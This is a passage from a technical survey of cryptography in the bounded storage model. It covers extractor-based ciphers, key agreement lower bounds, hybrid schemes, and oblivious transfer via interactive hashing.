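The same property lets Alice and Bob reuse the key with the next stream. Since the pad and the key together look almost uniformly random, the key still looks random to someone who has seen the pad. If the extractor's error is $\varepsilon$, each use adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the total error after $i$ uses is at most $i\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-300}$, they can use the key $2^{100}$ times. Even after Eve has learned the key and all earlier pads, the latest pad is within $2^{-100}$ of uniform,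 except with probability at most $2^{-99}$.

Reusing the key does not mean reusing the stream. Every message needs a new stream with more min-entropy than Eve can store.

Most extractors are unsuitable because they read their whole input. Lu built one that XORs a few stream bits for each pad bit, as Aumann and Rabin had done, but chose the positions with far less key. The positions are the vertices of an expander graph, a network in which each vertex has few neighbors but a random walk quickly spreads over the whole graph. Alice and Bob pick the first position at random and then walk from neighbor to neighbor. With 16 neighbors per vertex, each step takes four bits of key. In a stream of $10^{15}$ bits, a list of 100 positions would take about 450 bits of key instead of 5,000, and the probability that the walk misses a large set of positions would still be exponentially small.

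### Sample, then extract

Vadhan's method separates the choice of positions from the processing of the bits:

1. Alice and Bob use part of the key to run a sampler, a procedure that turns a short random string into a list of $t$ different positions. If someone assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every position in the stream, the average over the list must, with high probability, not fall much below the average over the stream.
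2. They sort the positions and save the $t$ bits as the stream goes by.
3. They use the rest of the key as the seed of an ordinary extractor and apply it to the saved bits. It can read all of them, since there are few.

The sampling lemma requires the sampler's condition, with each position's number representing the min-entropy that its bit contributes. A very surprising bit can contribute more than 1, so Vadhan caps the contributions and rescales them. The total error is the sum of the sampler's error, the extractor's error, and a term exponentially small in $k$.

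Cachin and Maurer's system is a special case that uses pairwise independence for both parts. Vadhan replaces it with a walk on an expander graph and an extractor by Zuckerman. Let $u = 1 - m/k$ be the fraction of the stream that exceeds Eve's memory, and treat it as fixed. For a pad of $\ell$ bits and an error $\varepsilon$, the key length $d$ and the number $t$ of stream bits read are

$$d = O\!\left(\log k + \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad t = (1 + c)\,\frac{\ell}{u} + O\!\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

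where $c$ is any positive constant and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The memory $n$ that Alice and Bob each need is roughly $t$.

The table compares the schemes, again up to constant factors. Most of the comparison comes from Vadhan.

| Scheme | Key length | Stream bits read | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachin and Maurer | $\log k$ | $\ell/\varepsilon^2$ | One party must announce a hash function |
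| Aumann and Rabin | $\log k \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ell \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Eve stores less than $1/\ell$ of all the streams together |
| Aumann and colleagues | $\ell \cdot \log k \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ell \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | |
| Ding and Rabin | $\log k \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ell \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Eve stores less than $1/\log \ell$ of the stream |
| Dziembowski and Maurer | $\log k \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ell \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | |
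| Lu | $\log^2(k/\varepsilon)/\log k$ | $\ell \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | The pad is much shorter than the stream |
| Vadhan | $\log k + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ell + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | |

In Vadhan's scheme, the error no longer multiplies anything, so extra security requires few additional resources. His sharper lemma also reduces the number of bits that must be read. In the satellite example, 41 percent of the stream exceeds Eve's memory, but the version of the lemma that Cachin and Maurer used guaranteed only 3 percent of the sample, so 1.7 billion saved bits gave a pad of only 50 million. With Vadhan's version, the guarantee for the sample can be made arbitrarily close to 41 percent, and a 50-million-bit pad takes little more than 120 million saved bits.

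There is not much room for further improvement. If Eve stores raw bits at random positions, only a fraction $u$ of the bits that Alice and Bob read are new to her, so they have to read about $\ell/u$ bits to get $\ell$ bits of pad. The key has a minimum length too. If there were no more than $m$ possible keys, Eve could work out the first pad bit for every key while the stream went by and store all the answers. A more careful version of this argument gives

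$$d \ge \log_2 m + 2\log_2(1/\varepsilon) - O(1).$$

For an Eve with a petabit and an error of $2^{-100}$, the minimum is about 250 bits, give or take a constant.

Dziembowski and Maurer's cipher still has the practical advantage of simplicity. If anyone ever builds such a system, its data rates will be at the limit of the available technology. At those rates, XORing bits into a running total may be feasible where a sophisticated extractor is not.

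### When the key leaks

Unlike with an ordinary cipher, a recorded ciphertext and the key are not enough to recover the message. Dziembowski and Maurer's example illustrates how little a leaked key helps. Suppose that Eve stored 8 percent of the array as raw bits, spread evenly over the rows. Once she learns the key, she can look up which 125 bits made each pad bit, but the chance that she stored all 125 is $0.08^{125}$, or about $10^{-137}$. Her chance of recovering even one of the 10 billion pad bits is about $10^{-127}$. Trying every key doesn't help either, since she can't compute the pad for any of them.

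A leaked key exposes all later messages but leaves earlier ones safe. If Eve learns the key before the stream starts, she can compute the pad along with Alice and Bob, using no more memory than they do.

Lu points out that Alice can therefore send Bob the shared key by ordinary public-key encryption just before the broadcast. If Eve records that exchange and breaks it later, for instance with a quantum computer, she still learns nothing about the message. The combined system depends on a hardness assumption only until the stream ends, which in the example takes a day and a half. With public-key encryption alone, the assumption would have to hold for as long as the message mattered.

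### What the proofs assume

The stream has to be random, but not perfectly so. Lu, Vadhan, and Dziembowski and Maurer all allow a biased or correlated source, provided that its min-entropy is sufficiently greater than Eve's memory. The satellite therefore can't use a pseudorandom generator to expand a short seed into a petabit stream, because the stream's min-entropy would be at most the length of the seed. An Eve with unlimited computing power could find a seed that produces the stream, store it, and regenerate the whole stream.

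When Alice and Bob use a key many times, Vadhan also requires each stream to remain unpredictable even to someone who has seen all the later ones. If a later stream repeated an earlier one, Eve could wait for the key to leak and then read the positions it selects from the repeat.

In the satellite example, Alice and Bob save only about 20,000 of the 16 billion bits broadcast each second, so their equipment can be much simpler than Eve's, which has to store a large share of the broadcast. But they must also agree exactly on their position in the stream. At 100 gigabits per second, each bit lasts only 10 trillionths of a second, and a slip of one position ruins everything that follows.

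The basic schemes also assume perfect reception, and XORing many bits magnifies errors. If Bob misreads 1 percent of the stream, the XOR of 125 bits is wrong 46 percent of the time, which makes his pad nearly useless. At 0.1 percent, the XOR is wrong 11 percent of the time, and Alice can compensate by encoding the message with an error-correcting code. *Error Correction in The Bounded Storage Model* (2005) largely solves this problem with schemes that tolerate a constant fraction of reception errors, however small $\varepsilon$ is, and are otherwise nearly as efficient as Vadhan's.

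Alice and Bob need to know that the stream and any public messages are genuine. If Eve could replace the broadcast with a string she had generated from a short seed, she would need to store only the seed. Cachin and Maurer therefore assume a channel that Eve can read but not alter. They note that Alice and Bob can relax this assumption for their public messages by using part of each new pad to authenticate them.

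All of these proofs are for an Eve who stores ordinary bits, and quantum memory needs separate proofs.

### Streaming algorithms under attack

Researchers have since used Vadhan's generator to study streaming algorithms, which process a long sequence of data with a small memory, for example to estimate network traffic statistics. The usual guarantees for these algorithms assume that the data do not depend on the algorithm's earlier answers, so they can fail if an adversary sees each answer before choosing the next piece of data.

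In 2021, Kaplan, Mansour, Nissim and Stemmer used the bounded storage model to construct a problem that a streaming algorithm can solve in little memory when the data are fixed in advance, but that provably requires polynomially more memory when an adversary adapts the data to the algorithm's answers. The 2026 monograph *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* presents their result.

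In this problem, the algorithm takes Eve's place. It first receives a set of records, each with its own key, and then a series of questions about averages over the records. A pad derived from each record's key and a long random string masks the information needed to apply a question to that record. The algorithm can't store the strings, so it can evaluate a question only on the records whose keys it kept. If the questions are fixed in advance, a small random sample of records gives accurate averages. But an adversary who adapts can ask many random questions, note which answers are too high or too low, and combine them into a question for which the sample is badly unrepresentative. Because the pad generator is secure against unlimited computation, the result doesn't depend on any hardness assumption.

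Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025), in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, instead limit the adversary's memory and need no generator. Their adversary sees the algorithm's latest answer. Within a round she can toss fresh coins and use unlimited scratch memory, but she carries only $b$ bits into the next round. Her next move depends only on those bits, the latest answer, and her new coin tosses. Her attack therefore amounts to switching among a limited number of streams that she could have written in advance, and the algorithm can be made reliable enough to withstand every way of switching.

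However, the algorithm's memory grows in proportion to $2^b$, so it doubles with each additional bit the adversary remembers. The best earlier algorithms for estimating the sum of squared frequencies, a standard problem in this field, work against adversaries with unlimited memory and need space that grows as the 0.4th power of the stream's length. For a stream of a trillion updates, the 0.4th power is about 63,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new method therefore saves space only against an adversary who remembers fewer than about 16 bits.

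## Key agreement between parties who share no secret

The encryption schemes above assume that Alice and Bob already share a key. If they share no key, they can use the stream to agree on one, but this takes more memory. Their memory then has to grow with the square root of Eve's, instead of depending mainly on the length of the pad they want, unless they send many long streams or assume that Eve's computing power is limited too.

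### Overlapping samples

In Cachin and Maurer's protocol for parties who share no secret, Alice and Bob each save the bits at random positions, chosen independently, and compare positions after the stream has ended. One of them then announces a randomly chosen hash function, and both apply it to the bits they both saved to get the key.

*On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* (Brzuska, Couteau and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an example in which Alice saves the bits at positions 3, 5, 11, 18 and 23, and Bob saves those at 5, 7, 8, 17 and 19. They have only position 5 in common, so the bit there becomes the key. Eve knows it only if she happened to save it or something that depends on it.

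Suppose each of them saves $q$ of the $k$ bits in the stream. The chance that both have saved a given position is $(q/k)^2$, so the expected number of common positions is

$$k \cdot \left(\frac{q}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{q^2}{k}.$$

To expect $s$ bits in common, the two parties must each save $\sqrt{sk}$ of the stream's $k$ bits, so even one bit in common requires saving $\sqrt{k}$ each. Similar arithmetic explains why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Since the stream has to be longer than Eve's memory $m$, each party must always save more than $\sqrt{m}$ bits.

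In Cachin and Maurer's example, a channel carries 40 gigabits per second for about two days, or $8.6 \cdot 10^{15}$ bits. Eve can store half a petabyte, which is 52 percent of the stream. Alice and Bob each save 39 gigabytes and expect to have 13 million bits in common. Hashing these gives them a 61-kilobyte key. Eve knows less than $10^{-20}$ of a bit about the key, except with probability about $10^{-3}$.

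The public discussion is short. Each party generates all the positions from two random numbers, as in the scheme with a shared key, so announcing them takes only 106 bits. Sending the hash function takes another 1.5 megabytes. As before, Eve must not be able to change these messages.

The square root of the stream's length is 12 megabytes in this example. Alice and Bob each need over 3,000 times as much storage because the proof requires 13 million common bits to reduce the error to $10^{-3}$. As in the scheme with a shared key, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many common bits. Here that requires ten times the storage, or about 390 gigabytes each for an error of $10^{-4}$.

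The parties need to run the protocol only once, because a small part of the 61 kilobytes can serve as the shared key for the ciphers in the previous section. But if this first key fails, everything they derive from it fails too, so a failure rate of one in a thousand is high.

### The quadratic bound

Dziembowski and Maurer proved in *On Generating the Initial Key in the Bounded-Storage Model* (2004) that no protocol with a single long stream can do much better than this square root. Salvail and Schaffner pointed out an error in the proof, and Dziembowski and Maurer corrected it in *The Bare Bounded-Storage Model* (2008).

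Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of bits that Alice and Bob can store. Let $\delta$ be the probability that they end up with different keys, and let $\varepsilon$ be the number of bits of information that Eve gets about Alice's key $K$. Then the entropy of the key satisfies

$$H(K) \le \frac{n_A n_B}{m} + h(\delta) + \delta n_A + \varepsilon,$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability $\delta$. In any useful protocol, the last three terms are tiny. What remains is the product of the honest memories divided by Eve's, or $n^2/m$ if Alice and Bob have $n$ bits each.

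The bound holds even if Alice and Bob can read the whole stream, save any function of it, and talk to each other before they decide what to save.

If Eve can store half a petabyte, the two parties must each store at least 95 megabytes to agree on a 128-bit key. For a key as long as the one in Cachin and Maurer's example, they must each store at least 5.9 gigabytes. Cachin and Maurer's protocol has each party store 39 gigabytes, which is less than seven times this lower bound.

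Because only the product of Alice's and Bob's memory sizes matters, a large memory on one side can make up for a small one on the other. If Alice can store as much as Eve, the bound no longer rules out a 128-bit key for a Bob with 128 bits of memory. In the protocol, if Alice has saved half of the stream, she will have about half of the bits Bob picks, however few there are.

### How Eve imitates Bob

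The proof is an attack by Eve. Let $A$ and $B_0$ be what Alice and Bob have in memory when the stream ends. Eve has seen the stream and every public message, but not the private coin tosses that determined which bits Bob saved. With unlimited computing power, she can list everything he might have in memory and compute the probability of each possibility. She then draws independent samples $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_q$ according to these probabilities. Each sample takes $n_B$ bits, so she has room for $q = \lfloor m/n_B \rfloor$ of them.

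In Cachin and Maurer's protocol, for example, each sample is another random set of positions and the stream bits at those positions. Eve in effect simulates Bob many times.

Alice tossed her coins independently of Bob's. Even someone who knows $A$ therefore cannot tell which of $B_0, \dots, B_q$ is the real one. Now let $I(X;Y)$ stand for the mutual information of $X$ and $Y$, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Alice's memory holds only $n_A$ bits, so it cannot have more than $n_A$ bits of mutual information with the whole list. Adding up the contributions one sample at a time gives

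$$\sum_{i=0}^{q} I(A; B_i \mid B_0, \dots, B_{i-1}) = I(A; B_0, \dots, B_q) \le n_A.$$

The sum has $q+1$ terms, none of them negative, so at least one is no larger than $n_A/(q+1)$, which is less than $n_A n_B/m$. Since the samples and Bob's real memory are interchangeable, Eve can swap labels in that term and get

$$I(A; B_0 \mid B_1, \dots, B_i) < \frac{n_A n_B}{m}.$$

She stores $B_1, \dots, B_i$. Given what she has stored, Alice and Bob now share less than $n_A n_B/m$ bits of information. By Maurer's general bound on key agreement, public discussion cannot turn this into a longer secret key, apart from the small error terms in the theorem. $\blacksquare$

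Eve may have to store fewer samples than she has room for, because extra knowledge can increase the information that Alice and Bob share from her point of view. For example, two independent coin tosses share no information, but to someone who knows their XOR, each toss determines the other.

### Many long rounds

When $m$ is much larger than $n^2$, the bound limits Alice and Bob to a small fraction of a bit from one stream. Dodis and colleagues noticed that such fractions can add up over many streams. Eve's attack fills her memory with samples from one stream, so she cannot repeat it for every stream and keep all the results.

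In the simplest version of their protocol, each party remembers a single position:

1. Alice sends Bob $2m$ random bits. She saves the bit at one random position, and Bob saves the bit at another that he chooses independently.
2. After the stream has ended, they tell each other their positions.
3. If the positions are the same, they both keep the bit. If not, they erase everything and start again with a new stream.

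They succeed with probability $1/(2m)$, so on average they need $2m$ streams. Each has to store only one position and one bit, which comes to 62 bits if Eve can store $10^{18}$ bits. They would have to send about $4 \cdot 10^{36}$ bits, so the protocol has no practical use in this form, but it proves that strangers can agree on a secret even if Eve's memory is exponentially larger than theirs.

The bit they keep is only partly secret. Eve must reduce the stream to half its length before she hears the position. If she saves every other bit, she knows the shared bit half the time and guesses it otherwise, so she is right 75 percent of the time. She can do better by storing a compressed approximation of the stream that agrees with it in nearly 89 percent of the positions. Dodis and colleagues prove that this is the limit. If a string retains a fraction $u$ of its min-entropy, Eve's chance of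 guessing a bit at a random position is at most $p$, where $p \ge 1/2$ and $h(p) = u$. For $u = 1/2$, this gives $p = 0.89$, so the shared bit has at least 0.16 bits of min-entropy. The failed attempts don't help Eve, because every new stream is independent of the earlier ones.

The full protocol uses the available memory better and removes what Eve knows:

1. Alice sends a stream of $2m$ random bits, and each party saves the bits at as many random positions as fit in memory.
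2. Bob sends Alice his positions. If they have any in common, she picks one at random and announces it, and both keep that bit. Otherwise she announces that there is none.
3. They erase the rest and repeat with new streams until they have $t$ shared bits.
4. Alice sends a random seed, and both apply an extractor to the $t$ bits. This gives them a short key that is almost perfectly random to Eve.
5. Alice sends one last stream, and they use the short key to derive a longer one from it, as in the previous section.

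A saved bit takes about $\log_2 k$ bits of memory because its position must be stored too. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of an overlap is therefore about $n^2/m$ per stream. For an error of $2^{-\lambda}$, the number of shared bits $t$ must be proportional to $\lambda$. The protocol takes about $\lambda m/n^2$ long rounds and $\lambda m^2/n^2$ bits of communication, and the final key can be as long as a constant fraction of $n$.

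Except for the repeated streams, the protocol follows the strict rules of the traditional version, so it is secure even if Eve has unlimited scratch memory while each stream passes.

Dodis and colleagues use the same approach for oblivious transfer, which the next section covers.

### How many rounds are necessary

If Alice and Bob have nothing in common when a stream starts, it gives them at most $n^2/m$ bits of secret information. Once they share even a short secret, one more stream can give them a much longer one, as the last step of the protocol shows, so the bound does not imply that they need at least $m/n^2$ long rounds. Even a small chance of having a short secret might be useful to them.

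Dodis and colleagues prove their lower bound by removing rounds from a protocol one at a time. Suppose a protocol begins with a long message from Alice. In the shortened protocol, Bob makes up this message himself and works out what he would have saved from it. He also draws up to $m/2n$ samples of what Alice might have saved and sends them to her with his next message. Alice then randomly picks memory contents for herself that are consistent with the samples. They then continue as in the original protocol.

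This works because of the earlier argument about samples. Given the samples, Alice's and Bob's memories are nearly independent, so it makes little difference if Alice picks hers separately. The change in the outcome is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{m}}$$

in statistical distance. The square root comes from converting mutual information into statistical distance. Eve gains almost nothing from the change either, since in the original protocol she could have drawn the same samples from the message and stored them.

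If a message is short enough for Eve to store in full, Bob can simply send it himself and its removal changes nothing. After all the rounds are gone, Alice and Bob would have to agree on a secret without communicating at all. They can't, because Eve could run Bob's part of the protocol herself. The removals must therefore have changed the outcome noticeably, which means that the original protocol had at least on the order of $\sqrt{m/n^2}$ long rounds and

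$$m\sqrt{\frac{m}{n^2}}$$

bits of communication.

This result assumes Eve has unlimited scratch memory during each round. If she is limited to $m$ bits throughout, each removal makes her attack harder to fit in memory. With $R$ rounds, she has room for only about $m/(Rn)$ samples, and the exponent in both lower bounds drops from $1/2$ to $1/3$. Dodis and colleagues leave open whether the number of rounds required is closer to these bounds or to the $m/n^2$ that their protocol uses.

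### An example with 125 petabytes

Suppose Eve can store $10^{18}$ bits, or 125 petabytes. The table gives the main terms for two sizes of the honest parties' memory, without constants, logarithmic factors or the factor $\lambda$.

| | $n = 10^9$ (125 megabytes) | $n = 10^7$ (1.25 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest key from one stream, $n^2/m$ | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |
| Long rounds in the protocol, $m/n^2$ | 1 | 10,000 |
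| Bits sent in the protocol, $m^2/n^2$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Lower bound on long rounds, Eve with scratch memory | 1 | 100 |
| Lower bound on bits sent, Eve with scratch memory | $10^{18}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Lower bound on long rounds, Eve without scratch memory | 1 | 22 |

With $10^9$ bits of memory each, Alice and Bob are exactly at the quadratic limit. With a hundredth of that memory, they would have to send 10,000 times as much data, or $10^{22}$ bits, which would take about 3,200 years at 100 gigabits per second.

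The factors missing from the table make agreement much harder. In Dodis and colleagues' version of the protocol, every saved bit is stored with a 61-bit position. A memory of $10^9$ bits holds only 16 million such pairs, and Alice and Bob would find a common position about once in 7,700 streams. They could avoid most of this extra storage if each generated their positions from two random numbers, as Cachin and Maurer do. They would then succeed at least once in three streams with $10^9$ bits of memory, and about once in 20,000 with $10^7$.

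Alice and Bob also need about 2,000 shared bits, because a 128-bit key at distance $2^{-100}$ from uniform requires 328 bits of min-entropy. Even with the compact positions, they would have to send about $10^{22}$ bits in the first case and nearly $10^{26}$ in the second.

Buying more memory would be far cheaper than running the many-round protocol. The one-stream bound permits a 128-bit key once each party has 1.4 gigabytes, and a real protocol that needed ten times as much would still use an ordinary amount of storage. The many-round protocol matters because it shows that parties who share no secret can get past the quadratic limit in the bounded storage model without any hardness assumption.

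### Starting from a computational key

Alice and Bob might avoid the problem with a hybrid scheme, in which an ordinary key agreement protocol such as Diffie–Hellman supplies the shared key for one of the ciphers in the previous section. Lu's argument for sending the key by public-key encryption would apply here too, because the stream would no longer be available by the time Eve broke the key agreement.

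The argument has a gap, because the proofs in the previous section assume that what Eve saves does not depend on the key. In a hybrid scheme, she has already seen public messages that determine the key. She can't compute the key from them in time, but she might be able to use them to save something from the stream that becomes useful once she has computed the key.

Dziembowski and Maurer constructed an example in which this happens. It combines Diffie–Hellman with private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an item from a database without revealing which item. One simple kind uses encrypted numbers that anyone can add without decrypting them. The user sends an encrypted 1 for the wanted item and an encrypted 0 for every other item. If the items are single bits, the database adds the encrypted numbers for all items that equal 1, and the total is an encryption of the wanted bit.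 More efficient versions have much shorter requests.

In Dziembowski and Maurer's example, the key agreement messages include such encrypted requests for the positions in the stream that the key selects. An eavesdropper with limited computing power learns nothing from the requests, so the key agreement is still secure by the usual definition. But Eve can treat the stream as the database, compute the encrypted answers, which are much shorter than the stream, and save them. Years later, when she has enough computing power, she decrypts them and obtains the bits that Alice and Bob used.

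The example refutes the general claim that any secure key agreement protocol can safely supply the key. It doesn't break any hybrid scheme that people would want to use, because plain Diffie–Hellman doesn't contain these requests and no sensible designer would add them.

### What Harnik and Naor found

Harnik and Naor, in *On Everlasting Security in the Hybrid Bounded Storage Model*, asked whether another hybrid scheme could be proved secure. In their model, Eve is limited to polynomial time until the stream ends. She may then keep $m$ bits, after which she has unlimited time and memory. Alice and Bob have much less than $\sqrt{k}$ bits of memory, because with more they would not need a computational assumption.

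Most security proofs in cryptography show how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to the underlying hard problem. They usually treat the attack as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Harnik and Naor prove that no black-box proof can establish everlasting security for a hybrid scheme of this kind, whichever hard problem it relies on.

The proof uses an imaginary world with a special machine. Anyone can give the machine a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and it returns several random solutions in a sealed form that takes exponential time to open. To someone with limited time, a sealed answer looks like a random string, so ordinary cryptography remains secure. But Eve can ask for random samples of what Alice might have in memory, given the stream and the messages so far. She needs these samples for the attack behind the quadratic bound, and she can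 store them sealed and open them after the stream has ended. Hybrid schemes therefore fail in this world even though key agreement remains secure, which a black-box proof would rule out.

Harnik and Naor also connect the problem to compressing logical formulas that have an enormous number of clauses but few variables. Compressing a formula here means producing a much shorter one that has a solution exactly when the original does. They had shown in earlier work that if this can be done efficiently, hybrid schemes can do no better than schemes that limit only Eve's memory. Any proof that a hybrid scheme does better must therefore prove or assume that efficient compression of this kind is impossible.

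Neither result gives an attack on Diffie–Hellman followed by a bounded-storage cipher. Harnik and Naor still consider it quite plausible that no hybrid scheme with little memory can achieve everlasting security.

They do prove security for a scheme that uses a random oracle, an idealized public table of random strings that is too long for anyone with limited time to read more than a tiny part of it. Alice and Bob agree on a key by ordinary means, look up the table entry with that number, and use the entry as the key for the bounded-storage cipher. If Eve looked up the same entry before the stream ended, the agreed key would be among the numbers she had looked up, so she would have broken the key agreement. Therefore, except with negligible probability, what she saves does not depend on the entry. This closes the gap in the argument, even if she can read the whole table later.

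In practice, Alice and Bob would have to replace the table with a hash function. This is common in applied cryptography, but Harnik and Naor warn that it is especially doubtful here, because the task may be impossible without a true random oracle.

They also prove a hybrid scheme secure if Eve can read only a fixed fraction of the stream, as in Maurer's first theorem. Eve must choose which positions to read, and if her choices regularly included every position the key selects, they would reveal the key. A time-limited Eve could use this to break the key agreement. The limit on her computing time is still essential, because the square-root bound applies even if she can read only a fraction of the stream.

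### What one-way functions add

Brzuska and colleagues limit Eve's computing time as well as her memory. They determine that the minimum computational assumption Alice and Bob need is the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. This assumption is weaker than the difficulty of the problem behind Diffie–Hellman, although nobody has proved either one.

Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Alice uses the generator to produce the stream and saves only the seed. Bob saves the bits at a few random positions and announces the positions after the stream ends. Alice then recomputes those bits from the seed, so they both have them.

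With the seed, Alice can use the whole stream while storing almost nothing. This resembles the case of the quadratic bound in which one party's large memory makes up for the other's small one. The bound does not apply here, however, because it is for an Eve with unlimited computing power.

According to *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions*, the protocol works for any polynomial gap between the memories, so Eve might have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ bits. The protocol takes one long round, and the stream has to be only slightly longer than her memory. In the example with $m = 10^{18}$ and $n = 10^7$, a little over $10^{18}$ bits would be enough, instead of $10^{22}$ or more.

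One round does not give everlasting security. If Eve later gains unlimited computing power, she can search for a seed that fits what she saved and then recompute Bob's bits. Brzuska and colleagues show that a second long stream can make the secrecy everlasting. Harnik and Naor's impossibility result does not rule this out, because it applies to schemes with a single broadcast, where Eve can store everything she hears before the broadcast.

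One-way functions are also necessary for a protocol to resist a time-limited Eve beyond the quadratic bound. To imitate Bob, Eve has to find random memory contents that fit what she has seen, which means running a function backward. If one-way functions did not exist, she could do this efficiently, and the attack behind the bound would no longer take unlimited computing power.

The necessity result is consistent with the many-round protocol, which allows an even larger gap and needs no one-way function, because it covers only protocols that do better than unconditional security permits. With one long round, those are protocols in which Eve's memory is much larger than $n^2$. Brzuska and colleagues extend the result to an Eve without scratch memory and to protocols with several long rounds. The extension to several long rounds can apply only to protocols with too few rounds to be unconditionally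 secure, since Dodis and colleagues' protocol would otherwise be a counterexample.

For $m = 10^{18}$ and $n = 10^7$, key agreement in one long round is possible only if one-way functions exist. With 10,000 rounds, multiplied by the factors that the table omits, Alice and Bob can agree on a key without one-way functions. Unconditional security against an Eve with scratch memory is impossible with far fewer than 100 rounds, and it is not known whether it is possible between these two figures.

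## Oblivious transfer when the other party is the adversary

In the protocols so far, Alice and Bob trust each other and defend against Eve, but oblivious transfer is for two parties who do not trust each other. Alice has two messages, and Bob receives the one he chooses. Alice must not learn which one he chose, and Bob must not learn anything about the other message.

Suppose Alice sells research reports on two companies, and Bob has paid for one report. If he tells her which company interests him, she may guess that he is about to buy its shares and buy some first. If she sends both reports, he gets one he hasn't paid for. A clerk they both trusted could take the reports from Alice and give Bob only the one he wanted, but oblivious transfer achieves the same result without the clerk.

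### Why ordinary messages are not enough

As Dowsley, Lacerda and Nascimento (2015) point out in *Commitment and Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model with Errors*, unconditionally secure oblivious transfer is impossible if the parties can only exchange messages over a noiseless channel. This is because any conversation that hides Bob's choice from Alice also lets him cheat.

Suppose Bob asked for report 0 and kept a record of the conversation. If Alice has learned nothing about his choice, the same conversation would have been just as likely if he had asked for report 1. So there are private random choices with which Bob would have sent exactly the same messages when asking for report 1. With unlimited computing power, he can find such choices and use them with the record to compute report 1, which gives him both reports.

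A limit on Bob's memory blocks this attack if the conversation is too long for him to store.

### What two parties can build from it

Suppose Alice and Bob want to find out after a first date whether they both want a second, without revealing a one-sided yes. Let $a$ and $b$ be their answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice offers two messages, 0 and $a$. Bob takes the first if his answer is no and the second if it is yes. Either way he receives the product $ab$, which is 1 only if both said yes, and he tells Alice the result. If he said no, he learns nothing about her answer.

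In a longer computation, neither party should see the intermediate results. Alice therefore picks a random bit $r$ and offers $r$ and $r \oplus a$ instead. Bob receives $r \oplus ab$. The XOR of his bit and hers is $ab$, but neither bit alone reveals it, so each party holds a share of $ab$. To XOR two shared bits, each party XORs their own shares, but to multiply them, the parties need two more transfers. Any computation on bits is a combination of XORs and multiplications, so they can do the whole computation on shares and reveal only the final result.

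This simple method works if both parties follow the instructions. *Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model* (Ding, 2001) cites Joe Kilian's 1988 theorem that every secure computation on private inputs, with two or more parties, reduces to oblivious transfer, even when parties cheat.

### From half the stream to a small sample

Ding, Harnik and colleagues (2007), in *Constant-Round Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model*, begin with a protocol that is easy to understand but needs a lot of memory:

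1. Alice sends a long random stream and stores all of it.
2. Bob stores the first half if he wants message 0 and the second half if he wants message 1.
3. Alice applies an extractor to each half and uses the two results as one-time pads for the two messages. She sends both ciphertexts and the seeds.

Bob sends nothing, so Alice can't learn his choice. If he can store only 60 percent of the stream, he lacks about 40 percent of its min-entropy, so at least one half remains unpredictable enough to hide a message. But an honest Bob has to store half the stream, so a cheating Bob needs only twice as much memory to store everything and break the protocol.

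To save memory, the two parties can each store the bits at random positions, as in the key agreement protocol of the previous section. After the stream ends, Alice lists her positions and Bob finds the ones they have in common. They then need two sets of Alice's positions to replace the two halves. Bob should have all the bits in one set and lack some in the other.

The protocol can't let Bob choose both sets. If he has secretly stored 60 percent of the stream, he knows roughly 60 percent of Alice's bits and can fill both sets with them. It can't let Alice choose the second set either, because she would then know that the first one was Bob's.

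### Interactive hashing

Interactive hashing solves this problem. Bob enters a string, and the protocol gives both parties two candidate strings. One of them is Bob's, but Alice can't tell which, and Bob has very little control over the other. *Interactive Hashing and reductions between Oblivious Transfer variants* (Savvides, 2007) traces the technique to protocols from the early 1990s in which at least one party had limited computing power. *Oblivious Transfer with a Memory-Bounded Receiver* (Cachin, Crépeau and Marcil, 1998) was the first paper to use it where both parties may have unlimited computing power.

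In the standard version, Alice repeatedly asks Bob for the XOR of the bits at certain positions in his $t$-bit string. No answer follows from the earlier ones, so each answer halves the number of possible strings, and two remain after $t-1$ questions.

Say Bob's string is 101. Alice first asks for the XOR of bits 1 and 2. Bob answers 1, which leaves 100, 101, 010 and 011. She then asks for the XOR of bits 2 and 3. He answers 1 again, which leaves 101 and 010. If his string had been 010, he would have given the same answers, so she can't tell which of the two is his.

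Bob must not see all the questions in advance. Suppose there are $2^{40}$ possible strings, about a trillion, and ten million of them would help him cheat. If Alice sent all 39 questions at once, he could look for two helpful strings that give the same answer to every question. Ten million strings form about 50 trillion pairs, and about 45 of those pairs would match. Bob could give the answers shared by one matching pair, and both remaining candidates would then be helpful to him.

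When the questions come one at a time, Bob must answer each one before he sees the next. Savvides proved that if a fraction $f$ of all strings would help Bob, his chance of getting two helpful candidates is at most $15.6805 \cdot f$. In the example, that is about one in 7,000. A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Interactive Hashing and Oblivious Transfer to a Storage-Bounded Receiver* (2015), also gives this bound and notes that little improvement is possible. Even if Bob enters a helpful string and answers honestly, the other candidate is helpful with probability close to $f$.

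In oblivious transfer, Bob's string is a code for his set of positions. Suppose each set has 100 positions and he knows 60 percent of Alice's bits. Fewer than one in $10^{22}$ of the possible sets contain only bits that he knows, so his chance of getting two such sets is at most about $10^{-21}$. If Alice masks each message with the XOR of the bits in one set, a single missing bit is enough to hide the message. (This calculation assumes that Bob stores raw bits. The security proofs also cover a Bob who stores functions of the stream.)

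### From thousands of rounds to five messages

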